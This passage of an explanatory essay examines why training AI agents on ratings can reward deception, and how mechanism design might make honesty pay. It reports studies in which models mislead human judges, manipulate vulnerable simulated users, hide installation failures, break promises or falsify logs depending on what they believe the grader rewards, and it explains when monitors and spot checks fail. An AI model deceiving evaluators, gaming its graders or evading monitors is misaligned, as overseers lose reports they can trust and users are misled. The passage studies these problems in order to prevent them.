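Some ambiguity can remain even if the developer knows those beliefs exactly. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two methods equally likely after a success. A success is really worth 11 with either method, but the ratings would be the same if it were worth 21 with errors suppressed and 1 without, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those wrong values would choose to suppress errors. More ratings can't resolve the ambiguity,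 because no evaluator ever sees a log that distinguishes the two kinds of success.

Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four simulated cases. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth case, the agent still hid failures because of this ambiguity. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

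### Early experiments with ratings

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Both were rewarded by automatic stand-ins for human judgment. The story model's rewards came from models trained on people's evaluations, either of similar arguments or of chatbot replies in general. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code tended to write a few simple tests.

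Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs. The readers had three minutes and could consult the story, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Training barely changed the correctness of the outputs, but it did change the judges' verdicts.

| Task and reward | Outputs approved (change, points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
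|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained story model invented or selected evidence more convincingly. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed more thorough ones. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

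In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

This goes beyond the sales game with credulous buyers, where the seller cannot tell the two groups apart and has to say "good" to everyone. A model that can recognize credulous users gains from misleading them and loses nothing with the others. A developer who samples conversations at random will rarely see the deception, because about 98 in 100 conversations are with users the model doesn't mislead.

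### Does better information remove the incentive?

If partial views cause the problem, evaluators who see more should reduce it. Wen and colleagues' results give this some support, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

A failed replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), found that the reward models in the story task never received the story. They received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training also received only a short opening piece of each story, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these pieces as lacking enough information to answer the question. An agent in that position can invent a quotation, but it has no means of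 finding the right answer and so cannot conceal it. It therefore lacks the private information that the four-premise argument requires.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They conclude that the original setup was unrealistic and greatly exaggerated the effect. The original study's first author told them that the limited view was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

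The replication does not isolate the effect of what the evaluator sees, because the agent also received more information. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw what they call reward hacking. They use that term only when accuracy falls as the reward rises, so Wen and colleagues' central finding, that approval rose while accuracy barely moved, would not count. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human judging, the other story reward or the programming task.

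Their result shows that a model can improve its rating by being right when both it and its evaluator have the means to find out the truth. But an evaluator with access to the facts may still miss them. Wen and colleagues gave readers the whole story, about 5,000 tokens on average, and only three minutes to check an argument against it.

Occasional checks may not be enough either. In the installation example with h = 0.5, suppose the evaluator investigates some silent logs and rates any hidden failure they find at its true value of −5. Hiding a failure still earns more than reporting it unless the evaluator investigates more than two thirds of silent logs. They can check fewer only if they become more suspicious of the rest or add a penalty for concealment.

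*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines fuller information with a penalty. A second model, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and reports any deception. A third model checks the monitor's claim, and the agent loses reward if the claim is confirmed. Li and colleagues prove that honesty results if the check is accurate enough and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's misjudgment. With h = 0.5 and half of attempts succeeding, if the monitor always caught hidden failures, a penalty of only 2 per hidden failure would be enough for reporting failures to earn the agent more reward than hiding them.

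In the formal game, though, a missed deception raises the agent's reward by as much as an exposed one lowers it. A monitor that caught fewer than half of the deceptions would therefore encourage them.

Training the monitor alongside the agent is meant to prevent this. In tests with small models, the method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also did 15.3% better at completing search tasks without deception, and 39.8% better at shopping tasks. It still worked when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. But the monitor can expose only deception that leaves evidence in the record of the agent's actions.

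An agent may also learn what its grader rewards and adapt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares two stages of one model's reinforcement learning. At each stage, the researchers made one version believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership demanded honesty, and another believe the reverse. The early model broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late model's behaviour depended much more on this belief, and it broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared in a test of whether the models would falsify a log. A grader known to reward honesty can make a trained model much more honest, but that honesty may not last if the model comes to believe the grader rewards something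 else.

### Ratings that come after the outcome

Another proposal is to ask for the rating later. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the chat can only predict how good the purchase will be, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. After the product arrives, the customer can judge the result. In the sales game, this would change the seller's reward from the sale to the buyer's payoff. Selling a bad car would then earn the seller −1, so lying about it would no longer benefit the seller, even with a credulous buyer.

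Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with assistants that knew the features of three products and advised a customer who did not. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings. One assistant trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met their requirement. A model also simulated the outcomes, which Liang and colleagues argue need not be accurate as long as the assistant's words cannot influence them.

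As assistants were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. One of these assistants claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did. The assistant trained on later ratings truthfully said that none of the products had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants trained in these two ways. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

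| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two assistants almost equally at first, although one was leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer who saw only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Later ratings clearly differed between the two.

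This is good evidence that delay removes the incentive to make false claims that a purchase will expose, but weaker evidence about other kinds of deception. Buyers in the human study learned whether the product met their requirement, while people who bought nothing got no further information. An assistant that talked someone out of a suitable product would therefore not have lost any rating for it. A later rating is also still based on a partial record, so a failed installation that the user never notices would not lower the rating, however long the developer waited.

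## Designing rules under which honesty pays

A rating given after delivery discourages false claims because it changes the assistant's reward for making them. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies such incentives in general. It assumes that participants are self-interested and looks for rules that lead them to a good result. These rules, called a mechanism, determine which messages participants can send and what happens after each combination of messages. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

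### The revelation principle

The revelation principle holds that any outcome participants can reach in equilibrium under one set of rules can also be reached under another, where they are asked only to report their private information and reporting it truthfully is an equilibrium. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson in 1979, extended it to participants who are uncertain about each other.

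To prove this, let s(t) be what a participant with private information t does in the original equilibrium. Suppose a mediator asks each participant for t, works out s(t) and plays it for them. If everyone reports truthfully, the outcome is the same as before. A participant who reported t′ would make the mediator play s(t′). But that participant could have played s(t′) in the original game and would have done no better, because s(t) was a best response. As Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) put it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, anyone with a reason to lie to the mediator would have had "an incentive to lie to himself" in the original game.

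We can therefore find out what any rules could achieve by examining only rules under which people report truthfully. In the sales game, suppose the seller and the buyer communicate through a mediator for as many rounds as they like. Myerson's general version of the principle also covers actions the mediator cannot control, such as the buyer's decision, so we can replace the whole conversation with a mediator that asks the seller about the car and then advises the buyer.

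The seller wants a sale whatever the car's quality, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium only if both reports lead to a sale with the same probability, y. The buyer then learns nothing about the car from the advice, and buying on the initial odds loses 0.4 on average, so y must be zero. This extends the earlier result to any form of conversation: this seller cannot persuade a sophisticated buyer to buy a car.

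### A market with sealed offers

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. The item is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They submit sealed prices at the same time, and if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

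In one equilibrium, the traders submit

Buyer's bid: 2v/3 + 1/12

Seller's ask: 2c/3 + 1/4

Buyers with values below 1/4 and sellers with costs above 3/4 submit their true values instead, but they never trade.

The buyer's formula comes from balancing two effects of raising a bid b by a small amount ε. The higher bid brings an extra trade, worth v − b, with probability 1.5ε. It also adds ε/2 to the price of any trade the buyer would have made anyway, which happens with probability 1.5(b − 1/4). At the best bid the two effects cancel, so v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives the formula.

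If v is 0.8 and c is 0.2, the buyer bids about 0.62, the seller asks about 0.38, and they trade at 0.50. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the bid is 0.48 and the ask is 0.52, so they miss a trade with a total gain of 0.2. In general they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Half of all pairs could gain from a trade, but only 28% of all pairs make one. The missed trades are the least valuable, so traders still get 84% of the possible gains.

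Now let a mediator do the shading. Both traders report their values, and the mediator completes the sale if v is at least c + 1/4, at the price

(v + c + 0.5) / 3

This is the price the original bids would have produced. A buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.151 on average by reporting it truthfully and 0.146 by reporting 0.7, because the mediator has already lowered the bid by the most profitable amount. Under the original rules, the same buyer would have gained only 0.113 by bidding 0.8.

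### Whether a low bid deceives

A buyer who has a value of 0.8 and bids 0.62 is not lying under Sobel's definition, because a bid is an offer, not a statement about value. The bid also cannot mislead the seller into a worse ask, since the seller chooses the ask without seeing it. A seller who saw the bid afterwards and knew the equilibrium could work out the buyer's exact value. Only a seller who mistook the bid for the buyer's limit would form a false belief. The buyer would be lying if they said "0.62 is the most I can pay", much like the trained buyer who said "I can go no higher".

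With the mediator, every report is true, but every pair makes the same trade at the same price as before, so honest reports alone make no one better off. The traders' loss is the deals they miss, and they miss them because each side wants a better price, even when neither side has a false belief.

### What the principle leaves open

Truthful rules can be very unfair. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out what a profit-seeking broker would do if the two traders could deal only through it. When v exceeds c by at least 1/2, the broker buys the item at v − 1/2 and resells it at c + 1/2. If v is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the seller receives 0.40, the buyer pays 0.60 and the broker keeps 0.20. Each trader's price depends only on the other's report, so both do best by telling the truth. But only one pair in eight trades, and the broker takes half the gains from those trades.

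Truthful reporting may also be only one of several equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding that the sealed-offer market has infinitely many equilibria, some of which produce no gains. The mediated version has the same problem. If every buyer reports 0 and every seller reports 1, nobody trades, and neither side can cause a trade by changing only its own report. Two agents that started training in this equilibrium would get no reward for becoming honest, just as a seller gets none in a babbling equilibrium.

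The principle does not explain how players find an equilibrium, so it does not show that training will find the truthful one. Garrido-Merchán notes that a central module that collects agents' messages and sends back advice can do more than a shared source of randomness. But truthful reporting must be worthwhile for the agents, and building the module does not ensure that.

Finally, the mediator has to keep to the rules. Once it learns that v is 0.8 and c is 0.2, it could set the price at 0.79 to please the seller. Buyers who expect this will go back to understating their values.

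### The limit on trade between two parties

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mediator's rules can make every worthwhile trade happen in equilibrium if traders may refuse to take part and no outsider adds money. The result requires that the ranges of v and c overlap and that every value in each range is possible.

In the sealed-offer market, a mediator would need outside money to get honest reports and complete every worthwhile trade. Suppose the mediator completed every trade in which v exceeds c, charged the buyer only c and paid the seller v. Neither trader's report would affect their own price, so both would report truthfully. But each trade would leave the mediator short by v − c. This shortfall averages 1/6 over all pairs, which is as large as the total gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no fully efficient rules require a smaller subsidy. They also show that,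 without a subsidy, no rules can do better in this market than the equilibrium that misses every trade in which v exceeds c by less than 1/4.

The original theorem's result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's cost could only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that the amount people will pay doesn't depend on their wealth, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can be possible when it does.

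People can exceed the limit too. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let traders talk before submitting their offers. The theorem also covers equilibria with conversation, yet these traders realized more of the gains from trade than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. They often agreed on a single price that reflected both their values. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a value of 0.4 could agree on 0.5, both submit it, and trade where sealed offers alone would have failed.

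Farrell and Rabin took an earlier version of this finding as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* reconciles the theory with the experiments by assuming that a small share of traders always reveal their values. An agent trained only on its own gains would not have this habit, or would lose it, because it gets a better price by understating its value to a partner who is honest. Language models also miss some of the possible gains when they bargain, and Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) relate this to the same theorem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*.

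### Auctions in which the bid does not set the price

With several buyers, a second-price auction can make honesty each buyer's best strategy, whatever the others do. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán works through the cases for a bidder whose strongest rival bids 7.

| Value of the item | Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (truthful) | Wins, pays 7 | 3 |
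| 10 | 12 | Wins, pays 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | Loses | 0 |
| 5 | 5 (truthful) | Loses | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | Wins, pays 7 | −2 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid decides only whether they win. A truthful bid wins exactly when the price is below the item's value to the bidder. If winners paid their own bids instead, bidders would bid less than the item was worth to them. With two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would bid half their value, and the seller would earn 1/3 on average under either rule.

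Language models do not always follow an incentive to bid truthfully. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a truthful auction 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most.

Training on auction profits would correct small errors only slowly. Suppose the item is worth 10 and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. A truthful bidder gains 2.5 on average. Bidding 9 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 9 and 10, so it lowers the average gain by 0.025, or 1%.

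The incentive to bid honestly also depends on an honest auctioneer. If the auctioneer could see a bid of 10 and invent a rival bid of 9.90, the winner would pay almost their own bid and would again have a reason to bid below their true value.

### Scoring forecasts when the facts come out

Sometimes the rule-maker can compare a report with what happens later. A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. For someone who believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

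p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a dealer believes a car has a 0.3 chance of lasting a year without repairs. The dealer's expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.57 for stating 0.9.

Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. If the dealer stated a probability q that the car would last, and earned q when it did and 1 − q when it did not, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the dealer would do best to state zero instead of the 0.3 he believes.

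Developers face the same problem when they reward a language model only for correct answers. Such a reward gives the model a reason to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, and no reason to admit that it is guessing. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence q with each answer and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as

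R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best to choose its likeliest answer and to state its true confidence. At p = 0.6, an honest statement earns 0.36, and claiming certainty earns 0.20.

The choice of scoring rule matters once it is part of a larger reward. The logarithmic score, which adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But with it, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence earns −0.07 on average, and it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. With the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence also earns 0, but an honest attempt never earns less than 0 on average.

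*SanSi* (2026) reports a training run with a related reward, which subtracts the probability that the model gave to its answer. Over three repetitions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 after supervised training. Accuracy was about the same. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards and finds that models can game the confidence part of the reward on practical datasets.

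In these experiments, the model gains nothing from what a listener does with its forecast, but a seller gains from a sale. Suppose the seller knows that a car is bad, and a trusting buyer will buy it if the seller puts the probability that it is good at 0.5 or more. Stating 0.5 brings a sale worth 1 and a Brier penalty of 0.25. As with any penalty for lying, the Brier penalty must be large enough to outweigh the sale, so the developer would have to multiply it by at least 4 to remove the gain from lying.

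### Peer prediction when the facts never come out

Some reports, such as a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant, have no later outcome to check them against. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring each reviewer on how well their report predicts another reviewer's, a method they called peer prediction.

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. A diner has a pleasant meal with probability 0.8 at a good restaurant and 0.2 at a bad one. After a pleasant meal, the probability that another diner also had one is 0.68, and after an unpleasant meal it is 0.32. The system treats a report of "pleasant" as a forecast that the other diner will report "pleasant" with probability 0.68, and a report of "unpleasant" as a forecast that the other diner will do so with probability 0.32. It pays each diner 1 minus the Brier penalty on that forecast.

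The table shows the average payment to a diner who had a pleasant meal.

| Report | Other diner is honest | Other diner always says "pleasant" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pleasant" | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| "Unpleasant" | 0.65 | 0.54 |

If the other diner is honest, the best reply is to be honest too, and by symmetry this also holds after an unpleasant meal. But if the other diner says "pleasant" whatever happened, the best reply is to do the same. In this equilibrium the reports carry no information about the restaurant, yet both diners earn more than they would if both were honest.

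*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which players who earned peer-prediction rewards coordinated on equilibria with uninformative reports. Most players without those rewards were consistently truthful, so the scheme made honesty rarer.

Later schemes try to remove the reward for mere agreement. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks respondents to predict how common each answer will be and rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. An answer that 30% of respondents give does well if respondents predicted only 20%, even though most of them disagree with it.

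Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The score for the answer it sees is

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

In the restaurant example, honest reports earn 0.066 on average. If both diners always say "pleasant" and the expert knows it, the reports earn zero because the expert already predicts "pleasant" with certainty. Qiu and colleagues show that, when everyone starts from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium yields a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose starting beliefs differ.

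To test the method, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

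This is good evidence that the score can correct one deceptive model among more honest ones. It doesn't show what happens if several models learn to agree with each other, a problem Qiu and colleagues largely leave to further research. If an expert didn't adapt, and kept assuming the diners were honest while both always said "pleasant", each report would earn ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, more than four times the reward for honesty. Qiu and colleagues trained the model on answer pairs prepared in advance, so it could not discover such a pattern by trial and error.

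### What one developer can change

Whether any of these rules works for a trained agent depends on what the agent is rewarded for. In a second-price auction, an agent rewarded for profit does best to bid its true value, but an agent rewarded for each auction it wins does best to bid as high as it can. The auctioneer sets the payment rule and the developer sets the reward, so the rule encourages honest bidding only if the developer includes the payment in the reward.

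The rule-maker must also be able to observe something that depends on the truth. Forecast scores require an outcome to compare with the forecast. Peer prediction requires reports from other people or models with related information. In a negotiation over one item, nobody else may ever learn the most the buyer would have paid. The buyer's developer, however, knows what budget it assigned in training and can penalize the agent for misstating that budget. That would stop the agent from falsely saying "0.62 is the most I can pay", but not from bidding 0.62 without saying anything. In the sealed-offer market, where bids need no words, forbidding such lies would not lower the agent's payoff.

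Making the agent reveal its value is another matter. The table gives the average gains in the sealed-offer market under the original rules.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids true value | Asks true cost | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Best response to a truthful seller | Asks true cost | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Shades as in equilibrium | Shades as in equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 |

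Both sides would be better off on average if both were truthful. But if a developer trained its seller to ask for its true cost while buyers were still trained to get the best price, its client's average gain would fall from 0.070 to 0.037. If the buyer's developer also trained for truthfulness, the seller's developer could then gain by training its seller to ask for more than its true cost again.

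Only someone who sets the terms for both sides, such as the operator of a marketplace, can change this. Albayaydh and Zhao note that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which more than 150 organizations have adopted, covers how AI agents find each other and exchange messages but not whether honesty is in their interest. They tested software that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before passing it on, which made results more consistent for both models. Such software can make agents follow an auction's format, but it cannot verify what their clients would really pay. The operator would still have to choose payments that make it worthwhile to report the truth, and an operator that profits from each trade may prefer the broker's rules.
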